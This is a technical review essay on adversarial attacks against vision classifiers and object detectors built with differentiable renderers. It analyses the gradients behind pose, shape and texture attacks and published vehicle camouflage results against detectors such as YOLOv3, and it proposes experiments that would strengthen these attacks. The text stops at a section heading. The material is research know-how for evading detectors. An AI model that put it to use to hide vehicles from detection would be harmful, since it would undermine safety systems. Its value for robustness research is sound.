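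For an untargeted pose attack, gradient quality hardly matters. Inception-v3 correctly classified a median of only 3.09% of random poses per object, so a random pose usually succeeds. Alcorn and colleagues report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. Attacks on newer models may depend more on a good search. According to *RenderBender*, the transformer ViT-B/16 was more robust to viewpoint changes than ResNet-50 in the 2022 work on the ViewFool attack.

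### Shape

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* uses a renderer that differentiates shading but not edges. Liu and colleagues argue that they can ignore visibility changes when the perturbations are infinitesimal.

By the Leibniz rule, the boundary and interior contributions shrink at the same rate as the movement gets smaller, so the boundary term never becomes negligible. The argument for ignoring it holds only at a single sample point, so it correctly describes the derivative of a sharp image with one sample per pixel, but not the derivative of each pixel's average colour.

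Shading alone can still be a good approximation, if the surface changes in fine bumps. Liu and colleagues give the derivative of a triangle's normal with respect to one of its corners as

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial v} = \frac{h\,n^\mathsf{T}}{\|h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the vector from the opposite edge to that corner, at right angles to the edge. The derivative's size is one over the triangle's height, so a given displacement tilts a small triangle more than a large one.

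Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes until each had more than 10,000 vertices, and in one test they limited each vertex's displacement to 0.002 along each axis. On a sphere of radius 1 with 10,000 vertices, the triangles are about 0.033 high. Moving one vertex outwards by 0.002 tilts a face by about 3.5 degrees, which changes its brightness by about 6% if the light strikes it at 45 degrees. In a 224-pixel image that spans 3 units, the same displacement moves the outline by only 0.15 pixels.

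To compare the two effects over the whole image, suppose the sphere is white and the colour jump at its outline is 0.65. Adding up the colour changes over all the pixels gives roughly these ratios:

| Distance over which the displacement varies | Effect of the moving outline, relative to shading |
|---|---|
| 0.033 (one triangle in a mesh of 10,000 vertices) | 0.06 |
| 0.33 (one triangle in a mesh of 100 vertices) | 0.6 |
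| 1 (half the width of the sphere) | 1.8 |

The size of the displacement does not change the ratio of the two effects, because both grow in proportion to it. A tight limit on displacement still helps, because it keeps a long series of steps from moving the outline across many pixels. A dense mesh leaves room for steep bumps within that limit. Stretching or bending the whole object requires the boundary term. Sliding the object sideways is the extreme case, since no normal changes and the shading-only gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues accordingly list visibility derivatives and adversarial poses as future work.

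Their gradient is also incomplete for patterned objects. They give each triangle a constant colour and set the derivative of the texture with respect to vertex positions to zero. That is correct inside a triangle, but the colour also jumps at the border between a red triangle and a white one, and that border moves with its vertices.

The gradient is useful within these limits. Under the 0.002 limit, random displacements fooled the classifier in 17.5% of cases, and optimized displacements fooled it more often. Alcorn and colleagues compare the effect of such tiny shape changes to repainting the surface, which is consistent with a gradient that accounts only for shading.

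Success on new viewpoints was much lower. Liu and colleagues took 500 views that the classifier got right, optimized the shape or the lighting on a few of them, and tested the result on the rest:

| What the attacker changed | Optimized on 1 view | Optimized on 5 views |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Lighting | 29.4% | 64.2% |

Edge bias could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between light and shape. Lighting moves no edges in a renderer without shadows, so the lighting gradient is complete, while the geometry gradient lacks the boundary term. Apart from the gradients, a change in lighting affects the whole object and is visible from almost every side, while a camera on the far side of the object cannot see a dent. On a matt surface, a point also keeps its colour when the camera moves, so adversarial lighting carries over to any view that shows the same parts.

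In Liu and colleagues' tests, adversarial shapes made for ResNet did fool four other classifiers that the attack had not used, at rates from 40.1% (DenseNet) to 71.1% (SqueezeNet). This makes it less likely that the shapes were simply too weak, and suggests that they depended heavily on the viewpoint. Training on more views might have fixed this without changing the gradient. To isolate edge bias, Liu and colleagues would have had to repeat the geometry attack with the same views and limits, adding only the boundary term.

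Xiao and colleagues show that a shape attack can work with an approximate edge gradient. Their attack used Neural Mesh Renderer, whose gradients did so badly in the pose test, yet it succeeded nearly every time in that renderer. This is probably because a mesh gives the attacker thousands of coordinates to adjust, so if the gradient is wrong at some vertices, moving many of the others can still lower the loss. A rigid object has only six degrees of freedom, and an error in any of them turns or shifts the whole object.

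### Texture

Averaging a texture attack over random viewpoints adds no boundary term to its gradient, because the viewpoint is fixed within each image. The gradient can still be unhelpful for optimization, for reasons unrelated to edges.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied two such problems in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* while optimizing camouflage for a virtual Audi. They rendered the car with ModernGL, the ordinary rasterizer that Alcorn and colleagues had to combine with finite differences. An ordinary rasterizer is enough for optimizing texture, as it was for Athalye and colleagues, once it outputs which point of the texture each pixel shows.

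A simple renderer gives a distant object's texture a sparse gradient. Suppose a door has 200 by 200 texture elements and covers 50 by 50 pixels. If each pixel reads one element, at most 2,500 of the 40,000 elements, or about 6%, change in that step. At twice the distance, the limit falls to 1.6%. Liang and colleagues fill the gaps by giving each unread element the gradient of the nearest element that was read, if it lies within a set distance.

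The other problem is conflict between views. Two cameras may see the same patch of paint, and the change that hides the car from one may expose it to the other. Liang and colleagues sort the views in a batch from highest loss to lowest. Working down the list, they remove from each gradient any part that lies along the gradients already processed, and then average the results.

For example, let the gradient be $(1, 0)$ for the view with the higher loss and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ for the other. Their plain average is $(0.1, 0.3)$. The method removes the part of the lower-loss gradient that opposes the other, which leaves $(0, 0.6)$, and the average becomes $(0.5, 0.3)$. For a step of size $\eta$, the losses change as follows:

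| Update | Loss in the harder view | Loss in the easier view |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $-0.10\,\eta$ | $-0.10\,\eta$ |
| After removing the overlap | $-0.50\,\eta$ | $+0.22\,\eta$ |

In this case, the method favours the view where the attack was doing worst, although the conflict remains. An attacker may want to favour that view if the car must stay hidden from every side.

Liang and colleagues tested each change separately. They optimized the texture against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and also tested it on Faster R-CNN, from 2015. The table gives average precision in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

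| Gradient used | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.75 | 40.95 |
| With gaps filled | 3.45 | 18.33 |
| With overlap between views removed | 8.63 | 31.63 |
| With both changes | 2.16 | 14.57 |

YOLOv3's average precision was 90.17% on the car without camouflage, so the ordinary gradient already produced a strong attack. Filling the gaps removed most of the remaining precision and increased the time per step by 18%.

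Both changes make the gradient less correct. If no pixel samples a texture element, the true derivative for that view is zero, so the copied value is wrong. The gain is still plausible because a camera at another distance will sample different elements, and a colour shared by neighbouring elements will still appear. Liang and colleagues found that performance improved as they widened the search for neighbours, then declined once gradients began to spread onto unrelated parts of the car.

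The ablation leaves some doubt about this explanation. The 2.16 figure matches the paper's result at 10 metres, so the comparison appears to cover only that distance and does not show that filling the gaps makes the attack more consistent as the distance changes. It also omits nvdiffrast's pre-averaged textures, which would fill the gaps without inventing values.

### The comparison nobody has published

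No published attack study appears to have changed only the gradient method while keeping the images, the attacked model and the computing budget the same. *RenderBender* sorts its 28 works by the attacker's goal, the part of the scene that changes and the attacked model, but not by gradient method.

The closest controlled comparison comes from shape reconstruction. *Unified Shape and SVBRDF Recovery using Differentiable Monte Carlo Rendering* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared gradients from five renderers, using the same rough starting mesh and optimization settings each time. Soft Rasterizer and PyTorch3D tended to produce poor shapes. Mitsuba 2, which used the biased reparameterization of 2019, left visible flaws. Nvdiffrast did better overall, and the paper's own renderer, which samples points on the edges, came closest to the true shapes.

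The setup placed the lamp at the camera, so every point visible to the camera was also lit. With no visible shadows and only direct light, the whole boundary term came from outlines in the image, the edges that mesh rasterizers try to handle. However, the developers of the winning renderer ran the comparison themselves. The images may also have differed, not just the gradients, because Soft Rasterizer computes the gradient of its own blurred image.

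*Learning to Rasterize Differentiably* (2022) argues that the exact form of a soft renderer matters little, provided the optimizer reaches the same minimum. In Luan and colleagues' test, the optimizers reached different minima, and the shapes were worse. An attack, however, can succeed at many different minima. Inception-v3 assigned random poses of Alcorn and colleagues' 30 objects to 990 of its 1,000 classes. Two gradient methods could therefore lead to quite different objects that both fool the model, so errors that spoil a reconstruction may harm an attack much less.

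Mitsuba 3 now makes the missing experiment fairly easy to run. Its `prb` and `prb_projective` integrators simulate the same light transport, but only `prb_projective` accounts for moving edges in the gradient. A researcher could run the same attack with each integrator, using the same starting poses, random seeds and target classes, then compare success rates after equal numbers of steps and after equal running times.

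## What does an attack lose when light transport is simplified?

Even a gradient that accounts for every moving edge can mislead the attacker if the rendered image is wrong. Many mesh rasterizers leave out shadows, gloss and bounced light, which can weaken an attack. The attacker tunes the object using images without these effects, so the model may receive a different image once they appear. The gradient also has no terms for these effects, so the attacker cannot optimize the object to exploit a shadow or a reflection.

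### How missing light weakens an attack

Suppose a camouflage patch has two kinds of stripe, which reflect 30% and 50% of the light. A renderer that models only direct light and matt paint draws them at brightness 0.30 and 0.50. Real paint may add a highlight to both stripes, or the patch may lie in shadow. Image files usually store brightness on the sRGB curve, which gives more of the range of values to dark tones, and the attacked model receives the stored values.

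| Condition | Dark stripe | Light stripe | Ratio | Difference in stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct light, matt paint | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.15 |
| Highlight adds 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Shadow removes 60% of the light | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.10 |
| Highlight adds 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.20, clipped to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The weaker highlight and the shadow each remove about a third of the contrast the model receives. The stronger highlight overexposes both stripes, erasing the pattern. Many attacks limit how far the colours may change, so their patterns have little contrast to lose.

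The gradient suffers differently. Suppose sunlight of brightness 1 falls on a road and on the car door beside it. The road reflects a fraction $w$ of the light, a fifth of that reaches the door, and the door reflects a fraction $\rho$ of everything it receives. The door's brightness is

$$I = \rho\,(1 + 0.2\,w)$$

A direct-light renderer computes $I = \rho$ instead. With $\rho$ and $w$ both at 0.5, the derivatives of the door's brightness are:

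| What the attacker repaints | True derivative | Direct-light renderer |
|---|---|---|
| The door | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| The road | 0.1 | 0 |

An attacker who paints the door gets a gradient that is 9% too small but has the right sign, while one who paints the road to change how the door looks gets no useful gradient. Similarly, a renderer with only matt surfaces provides no useful gradient for turning a shiny sign until the sun's reflection covers the lettering.

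Even where a simplified renderer's derivative is right, the attacker may multiply it by the wrong $dL/dI$. A highlight adds to the paint's brightness, so leaving it out doesn't affect the derivative of the image with respect to paint colour. But leaving it out does change the image, and therefore the model's sensitivity to each pixel.

To measure the total cost, let $S_{a \to b}$ be the success rate of an attack optimized with lighting model $a$ and tested with lighting model $b$. Studies of cross-renderer transfer usually compare $S_{\text{simple}\to\text{simple}}$ with $S_{\text{simple}\to\text{full}}$. The cost of simplifying the light is a different gap:

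$$S_{\text{full}\to\text{full}} - S_{\text{simple}\to\text{full}}$$

Suppose an attack optimized in the simple renderer succeeds 100% of the time there and 60% in the full renderer, while an attack optimized in the full renderer succeeds 70% of the time. The first attack's success falls by 40 points on transfer, but simplification accounts for only 10. The other 30 arise because the fully lit scene is harder to attack.

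### From Neural Mesh Renderer to Mitsuba

Xiao and colleagues ran the most detailed of these transfer tests. They used objects from seven classes, all in one plain colour, so that the models had to recognize them by shape. For each class they chose 72 combinations of camera and light under which the models recognized the unaltered object. For each combination, they then tried to make the model classify the object as each of the other six classes, for a total of 3,024 attacks per model. Each attack ran five rounds of 1,000 steps to find a suitable weight for the smoothness penalty.

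The shape attacks nearly always succeeded in Neural Mesh Renderer, although the changes were slight. In each trial of a study with 49 participants, a person saw an altered object for two seconds and chose between its true class and the attacker's target. Participants chose the true class in 99.29% of trials.

When Xiao and colleagues redrew the shapes in Mitsuba, the untargeted success rate depended heavily on the class that the attack had originally aimed for:

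| Class the attack had aimed for | DenseNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| Bicycle | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| Boat | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Bottle | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| Chair | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| Dining table | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Sofa | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| Average | 59.8% | 60.9% |

Mitsuba's lighting was the same whatever the target, so it cannot by itself explain a spread from 32.1% to 83.3%.

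Missing shadows could still explain part of the fall, because Neural Mesh Renderer doesn't draw them. The attack moved the surface most at sharply curved parts near the camera, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the large effect that moving a vertex there has on the normals and therefore on the shading. Suppose half of the light is ambient and half comes from a lamp, and the attacker tilts a triangle under a chair's seat so that it catches 50% of the lamp's light instead of 70%. In Neural Mesh Renderer, the triangle's brightness falls from 0.85 to 0.75. In Mitsuba, the seat blocks the lamp, so the brightness is at most 0.50 both before and after the tilt, and the attacker's change disappears.

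The 60% averages may also overstate how well the attack transferred. Xiao and colleagues made sure the models recognized every unaltered object in Neural Mesh Renderer, but their main results give no error rate for unaltered objects in Mitsuba. If DenseNet misclassified 20% of the unaltered objects in Mitsuba, along with their altered versions, the attack fooled it on only about 50% of the objects it could otherwise recognize. They also do not report $S_{\text{full}\to\text{full}}$, because they used Mitsuba as a renderer without gradients.

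### Attacking a scene with unknown lighting

In practice, the attacker may not know the camera and light settings of the final scene. Xiao and colleagues propose a way to estimate them from one photorealistic render, given the object's mesh and a mask that marks its pixels:

1. Adjust the camera in Neural Mesh Renderer until the object's silhouette matches the mask.
2. Keep that camera and adjust the lights until the shaded object looks like the one in the render. The lighting model has five distant lights and one ambient light.
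3. Optimize the object's shape under these estimates, with small random changes to the camera and lights so that the attack tolerates errors in them.
4. Put the altered object back into the original scene and render it with the photorealistic renderer.

Neural Mesh Renderer's edge gradients are well suited to matching a silhouette. The lighting step can only be approximate, because it uses one set of distant lights that shines equally on every part of the object, while shadows and bounced light make the real illumination vary from place to place.

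Xiao and colleagues show two successful examples in Mitsuba. In an outdoor scene, a classifier that had recognized an airliner identified the altered version as a hammerhead shark, the intended target. In an indoor scene, an altered model of a rabbit made the detector YOLOv3 miss a nearby chair. The examples show that a targeted attack can still work after the change of renderer, although targeted attacks barely transferred in the larger test. But two examples don't establish a success rate, and nobody has separated the benefit of estimating the light from that of the random changes in step 3.

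### Transfer to game-style renderers

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* altered the textures of furniture and other objects in virtual homes. Neural Mesh Renderer supplied the gradients, and the attack could change each pixel by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Without the attack, PACMAN, a question-answering agent from 2018, answered 40% to 50% of questions correctly, depending on how far it started from the object it was asked about. The attack reduced its accuracy to between 3% and 6%.

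The attack became weaker when the virtual homes' original renderer drew the altered objects. The study presents this test as a step towards more realistic light, but that renderer uses OpenGL, a rasterization interface that Alcorn and colleagues also used for their pose search. OpenGL does not trace bounced light by itself, so the original renderer may not have differed much in light transport from the one used to create the attack.

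The study suggests more ordinary causes. The altered textures had to be saved as JPEG files, which discard fine detail and often store colour at half the resolution of brightness. A pattern that alternates between two equally bright colours can therefore average out to one. The settings of the two renderers also differed slightly, and the attack may have fitted the first renderer too closely. An attacker could rule out JPEG as a cause by saving the textures without compression.

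Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, moved texture attacks from PyTorch3D to the game engine Unity. They attacked Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier from 2018, with ten objects seen from 60 directions. The table gives the share of each classifier's original accuracy that the attack removed, averaged over the objects:

| Largest pixel change (scale 0 to 1) | MobileNetV2, PyTorch3D | MobileNetV2, Unity | Inception-v3, PyTorch3D | Inception-v3, Unity |
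|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 59% | 89% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 63% | 93% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 64% | 99% | 38% |

This measure includes a control that the Mitsuba test lacks. Meloni and colleagues recorded accuracy on unaltered objects separately in each renderer, so a view that a classifier misclassified in Unity before the attack does not count as a success. They also left out objects that MobileNetV2 never recognized.

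Raising the limit on pixel changes tenfold lowered accuracy in Unity by only another 5 to 7 points, so the limit was probably not the main obstacle to transfer. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between objects. For Inception-v3, altering one object reduced accuracy in Unity to zero, while altering another raised it by 8% to 15%.

PyTorch3D used one colour map and matt shading, while Unity's materials can also specify how metallic and smooth a surface is. Meloni and colleagues expected the renderers to match best for dull materials in neutral light. If gloss caused most of the loss, attacks on their shiniest objects should have transferred worst, but they did not group the results by shininess. They also converted the objects from Unity's file format to PyTorch3D's and back, which may have altered more than the textures.

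Meloni and colleagues also used Unity to choose which parts of the texture to alter. They computed which pixels of Unity's images most affected the classifier, then blocked the gradient at all other pixels in PyTorch3D. A strict threshold for selecting pixels left more of the texture untouched but weakened the attack, while a looser one gave a better compromise.

### Attacks optimized in a path tracer

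An attacker can avoid the mismatch by optimizing in the more realistic renderer from the start, but path-traced gradients are slower to compute and noisier. Li attacked VGG16 this way with redner, and Phute and colleagues used Mitsuba 3 for *ALLUDE*.

*REVAMP* (Hull, Wang and Chau, 2023) turned the approach into a Python library. The user picks a scene, an object, a target class and a number of camera positions. Mitsuba renders the scene with shadows, reflections and refraction (the bending of light as it passes into water or glass). The library then changes the object's texture by projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient but keeps the total change within a limit.

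The short demonstration paper by Hull and colleagues includes a mailbox meant to be detected as a stop sign, a desert mesa as a bus, and an underwater cube as an aeroplane. The cube suits a path tracer because moving water casts bright and dark bands across it, whereas a direct-light rasterizer would draw it evenly lit. But the paper reports no success rates and includes no version of the attack optimized in a rasterizer.

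*UNDREAM*, which uses Unreal Engine for the image and Mitsuba for the gradient, reduced a model's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%, but only with no effective limit on colour changes. It doesn't include a comparison with simpler lighting either, so neither tool measures the gap between $S_{\text{full}\to\text{full}}$ and $S_{\text{simple}\to\text{full}}$.

### Camouflage that accounts for changing light

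Research on vehicle camouflage has moved towards richer lighting, though not always with a path tracer. A common shortcut is to render the car once and then brighten or darken the finished image. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* argues that this does not fully account for the object's shape and how light falls on it. For example, the roof may be five times as bright as the door at noon but darker than the door at sunset, so no single brightness factor can turn one image into the other. The paper's method instead varies the environment inside a differentiable renderer.

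*Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAC, which simulates changes in illumination by modeling how light interacts with the object. GRAC also reweights gradients that conflict between viewpoints and smooths the texture. Another 2025 method, by Liu, Yan and colleagues, combines global illumination, which includes bounced light, with a neural network that makes the paint look natural.

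The most informative numbers come from *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique builds an object out of many soft, partly transparent ellipsoids fitted to photographs. Ordinary splatting stores a colour for each viewing direction, and that colour includes the effect of the original lighting. *R-PGA* stores the surface's base colour, roughness, metallic quality and normals separately, and lights the surface with an image of the surroundings. It also approximates bounced light and accounts for surfaces that block the light.

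R-PGA's attack changes only the base colours. The bounced light comes from values fitted beforehand, so it apparently stays the same when the paint changes. If so, R-PGA reduces the error in the image, but its gradient still omits the paint's effect on bounced light, and the attack cannot exploit that effect. The direct-light renderer in the road example has the same limitation.

Lou and colleagues optimized the camouflage against YOLOv3 and tested it on six detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. They rendered 4,320 images per method, across six kinds of weather, four distances and a full circle of views. They also removed one part of R-PGA at a time. Lower average precision means a stronger attack:

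| Version of R-PGA | Average precision over six detectors |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.068 |
| Without extra practice on difficult conditions | 0.097 |
| Without backgrounds that match the new lighting | 0.107 |
| Without separate materials and relighting | 0.126 |

Removing the materials and relighting weakened the attack most, which is some evidence that better light simulation helps. However, this removed the materials, the changes of light during optimization, and the bounced light together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

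Ordinary splatting may also have weakened the attack in a way unrelated to light. If the renderer stores a different colour for each viewing direction, the optimizer can give the car a pattern that looks different from the left than from the right, which real paint can't reproduce. Lou and colleagues identify this inconsistency as a fault of ordinary splatting, so part of the improvement may come from correcting it.

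They also tested printed camouflage on a 1:24 toy car, with about 1,200 photographs per method. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision for the unaltered car and five of the camouflages:

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| GCAC (2025) | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| GRAC (2025) | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 |
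| ACTIVE (2023) | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

The detector found the unaltered car almost equally well in all three conditions, so the differences in the other rows reflect how lighting affected the camouflage. GCAC, the method that fills gaps in the texture gradient, worked well in normal light but lost most of its effect in low light. GRAC varied less, as expected from its light model, but mainly because it was weaker in normal light, and in low light it performed as poorly as GCAC.

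R-PGA was the strongest attack in every condition, but it was not the least affected by changes in light. From normal to low light, average precision rose by 0.18 with R-PGA and by 0.15 with ACTIVE, an older camouflage that Lou and colleagues do not list among the methods designed for changing light. R-PGA's advantage in the photographs therefore seems to come from a generally stronger pattern rather than a special resistance to changes in light. The advantage is also smaller than the 0.061 that Lou and colleagues report over the best competitor, because they measured it against RAUCA-E2E. ACTIVE had a better average than RAUCA-E2E, and R-PGA's lead over ACTIVE is 0.044.

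Even with realistic lighting, R-PGA's camouflage did not work well on every detector. In the simulator, it reduced average precision only from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP, both of which are newer than YOLOv3.

### What else changes with the renderer

None of these results isolates light transport. Each comparison changed something else that could also weaken or strengthen an attack:

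| Comparison | Difference in lighting | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues: Neural Mesh Renderer to Mitsuba | Shadows and bounced light | Possibly the smoothing of normals and edges, and colour encoding |
| *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*: Neural Mesh Renderer to OpenGL | Unknown settings | JPEG compression |
| Meloni and colleagues: PyTorch3D to Unity | Gloss and other material properties | File conversion, and possibly texture filtering |
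| Lou and colleagues: R-PGA with and without relighting | Materials, changing light and bounced light together | Whether colours can depend on the viewpoint |

These other differences can be as large as the effects of light. If each pixel covers several stripes of the striped patch, a renderer that reads one point of the texture per pixel draws some pixels at 0.30 and others at 0.50. A renderer that averages over each pixel's area draws them all at about 0.40, which removes the pattern just as the strong highlight did, even though the light is the same.

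Colour encoding also matters. If one renderer passes raw brightness to the model and the other passes sRGB values, the difference between the stripes falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and their average rises from 0.40 to 0.66. For a shape attack, how the renderers handle normals may matter most. One may shade each triangle uniformly, while another blends the normals of neighbouring triangles, which smooths away the small facets the attack depends on.

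A researcher could avoid all these differences by using one path tracer throughout. Mitsuba lets users limit the number of times light bounces while keeping the textures, materials and colour encoding the same. The researcher could optimize one attack with direct light only and another with full light, then test both with full light to measure how much an attack loses when optimization ignores bounced light. Replacing glossy materials with matt ones during optimization would measure the loss from ignoring gloss. Shadows would need a separate test, because a path tracer draws them even when it simulates only direct light.

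## Can one renderer supply the image and another the gradient?

An attacker can render the image with a realistic renderer and take the gradient from a simpler one. This is useful when the realistic renderer is slow to differentiate or provides no derivatives. *RenderBender* classes both the driving simulator CARLA and Unreal Engine, the game engine it runs on, as non-differentiable, but researchers still use them because they offer varied scenes, lighting and weather.

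### Swapping the renderer in the backward pass

Let $R$ be the realistic renderer and $S$ the simple one, with derivative tables $J_R$ and $J_S$. The attacker wants to lower the loss on the realistic image. Write $u$ for $dL/dI$ at that image and $u_S$ for $dL/dI$ at the simple one. The three possible gradients are

$$\text{true: } g = J_R^\mathsf{T}u \qquad \text{borrowed: } \hat g = J_S^\mathsf{T}u \qquad \text{simple renderer only: } J_S^\mathsf{T}u_S$$

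The borrowed gradient uses the correct sensitivity to each pixel, but the simple renderer's account of how the pixels respond to the scene. In code, the attacker passes the model the image

$$I = S(p) + \mathrm{stop}\big(R(p) - S(p)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}$ tells the software to treat its contents as a constant. The value of $I$ is the realistic image, and its derivative is the simple renderer's. The two images must line up, because a shift of a few pixels would send each pixel's sensitivity to the wrong part of the texture.

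Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the same idea against defences that clean up an image before classifying it. The clean-up step often has no useful derivative, but it changes the image very little. They ran the step normally in the forward pass, and in the backward pass treated it as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In the general version, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), any differentiable function that approximates the step can replace the identity. With this and two other techniques, they completely broke six of the nine defences they examined and partially broke a seventh.

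They also tried using the approximation in both passes. Depending on the defence, the attack failed completely or was many times less effective. The equivalent in 3D is the usual practice of optimizing entirely in the simple renderer and hoping that the result transfers. Their result gives some reason to expect an attack that combines the two renderers to do better, but a renderer is harder to approximate than a clean-up step that barely changes its input.

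Athalye and colleagues often needed more steps with BPDA, because its approximate gradient makes each step slightly wrong. In a test on only two images, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that the exact gradient always worked better. BPDA is therefore most useful when the exact gradient is unavailable or takes too much computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still uses it for a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, because differentiating through that model takes too much time and memory. Attackers can face the same problem with path tracers.

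### When a borrowed gradient lowers the loss

As with a gradient that omits the boundary term, a small step of $-\eta\hat g$ changes the loss by about $-\eta\,(g\cdot\hat g)$, so it lowers the loss if $g\cdot\hat g$ is positive. This product may not be positive even when two renderers produce similar images, just as the gradient in the one-pixel example had the wrong sign even though the colour was right.

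Lighting errors alone can also break the condition. Suppose a car's roof receives light of brightness 1.0 and its shaded door receives 0.2, but the simple renderer lights both at 1.0. First, let the attacker choose one colour for the roof and another for the door, with pixel sensitivities of 1 on the roof and −2 on the door. Then let the attacker use a repeated pattern of two colours, A and B, that both appear on the roof and the door. The sensitivities for A are 1 on the roof and −2 on the door, and for B they are −1 and 1.5. Multiplying each sensitivity by the light and adding up gives:

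| Paint | True gradient | Borrowed gradient | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour for the roof, one for the door | (1, −0.4) | (1, −2) | 1.8 |
| Two colours, each on both roof and door | (0.6, −0.7) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.95 |

With separate colours, the loss falls about 75% as much as it would for an equally long step along the true gradient. The loss rises with the repeated pattern because the simple renderer gives the door too much weight, so the door's contribution to the gradient outweighs the roof's.

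More generally, suppose each pixel shows its own texture element, and pixel $i$ receives light $a_i$ in the realistic renderer and $c_i$ in the simple one. Then

$$g\cdot\hat g = \sum_i a_i\,c_i\,u_i^2$$

which is never negative. That guarantee disappears once several pixels share the same paint. Repeated patterns share paint across the car, and EOT shares it across images, since a door may be in sunlight in one view and in shade in the next.

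In a shape or pose attack, the inner product can also be zero, for example if the object affects the image only through a shadow that the simple renderer leaves out.

An attacker can measure the inner product directly by nudging the scene parameters along the borrowed gradient:

$$g\cdot\hat g \approx \frac{L(p+\delta\hat g) - L(p-\delta\hat g)}{2\delta}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the realistic image. The check takes two realistic renders, however many parameters the scene has. *UNDREAM* is close to this mixed scheme, since it takes images from Unreal Engine and gradients from Mitsuba, but most work that combines renderers uses them differently.

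### PAV-Camou: two renderers in one image

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents PAV-Camou, a vehicle camouflage that uses two renderers for each image. PyTorch3D draws the painted panels, and CARLA draws the road, the background and the unpainted parts of the car. An earlier camouflage, *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), also placed a differentiably rendered car in a photorealistic scene, but PAV-Camou uses PyTorch3D only for the painted panels.

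If $I_D$ is the PyTorch3D image, $I_C$ the CARLA image and $P$ a mask that is 1 on the painted panels and 0 elsewhere, the detector receives

$$I = P\,\mathcal{E}(I_D) + (1-P)\,I_C$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ applies random changes such as brightness and contrast. To make the mask, PyTorch3D draws the car with one grey for the panels to be painted and another for the rest. It uses no directional or point lights, because reflections could make the two greys overlap. A threshold between them then gives the mask. Liu and colleagues also rescaled the camera coordinates and shifted the car to align the two renders.

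In PAV-Camou, PyTorch3D supplies both the image and the gradient wherever there is adversarial paint, because the derivative of $I$ with respect to the texture is $P\,d\mathcal{E}(I_D)/dT$. The CARLA part of the image does not depend on the texture, so Liu and colleagues rendered it in advance, making 6,336 training images at 72 locations. If CARLA had supplied the image of the painted car and PyTorch3D only the gradient, CARLA would have had to render the car 31,680 times over the five passes through the data.

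They optimized the texture against Faster R-CNN, printed it and stuck it to a 1:20 model of a Chevrolet Impala on a rotating platform. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The results for the other detectors show whether the texture transfers to models it was not optimized against.

| Detector | Unaltered car | PAV-Camou | Without CARLA | Without the adjusted texture map |
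|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | 81.8 | 9.1 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| YOLOv3 (2018) | 62.5 | 1.1 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| SSD (2016) | 84.1 | 70.5 | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| DETR (2020) | 80.7 | 20.5 | 39.8 | 47.7 |
| DINO (2022) | 58.0 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| DDQ (2023) | 78.4 | 14.8 | 28.4 | 23.9 |

Removing CARLA weakened the attack on every detector and raised the average from 21% to 51%. Before the attack, Liu and colleagues also adjust the map between the flat texture and the car's surface so that the printed pattern stretches less on curved panels. Omitting this adjustment is a much simpler change, but it raised the average to 52% (last column).

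The 77-point gap for YOLOv3 is hard to interpret. YOLOv3 detected the car with camouflage made without CARLA more often than the unaltered car. But in the same physical tests, it detected the car in only 4.5% of frames with CAC, an older camouflage that also relies on a differentiable renderer. An attack can therefore do well against YOLOv3 without PAV-Camou's combination of renderers, and the texture made without CARLA may have been a poor one.

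The sample is also small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/88, so each probably comes from 88 frames. SSD's improvement from 77.3% to 70.5% would then be a difference of six frames. Neighbouring frames of a rotating car look alike, and each column covers one printed texture on one model car, so the figures do not show how much results vary between optimization runs.

The ablation's main limitation is that it doesn't measure how realistic light affects adversarial paint, because PyTorch3D lights the paint in both versions. The versions differ in the realism of the wheels, windows and surroundings, and presumably in the variety of backgrounds, since CARLA supplied those too. CARLA is also a game-engine renderer, not a path tracer, although Liu and colleagues describe it as physically based.

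### CAMOU: imitating the renderer and the detector

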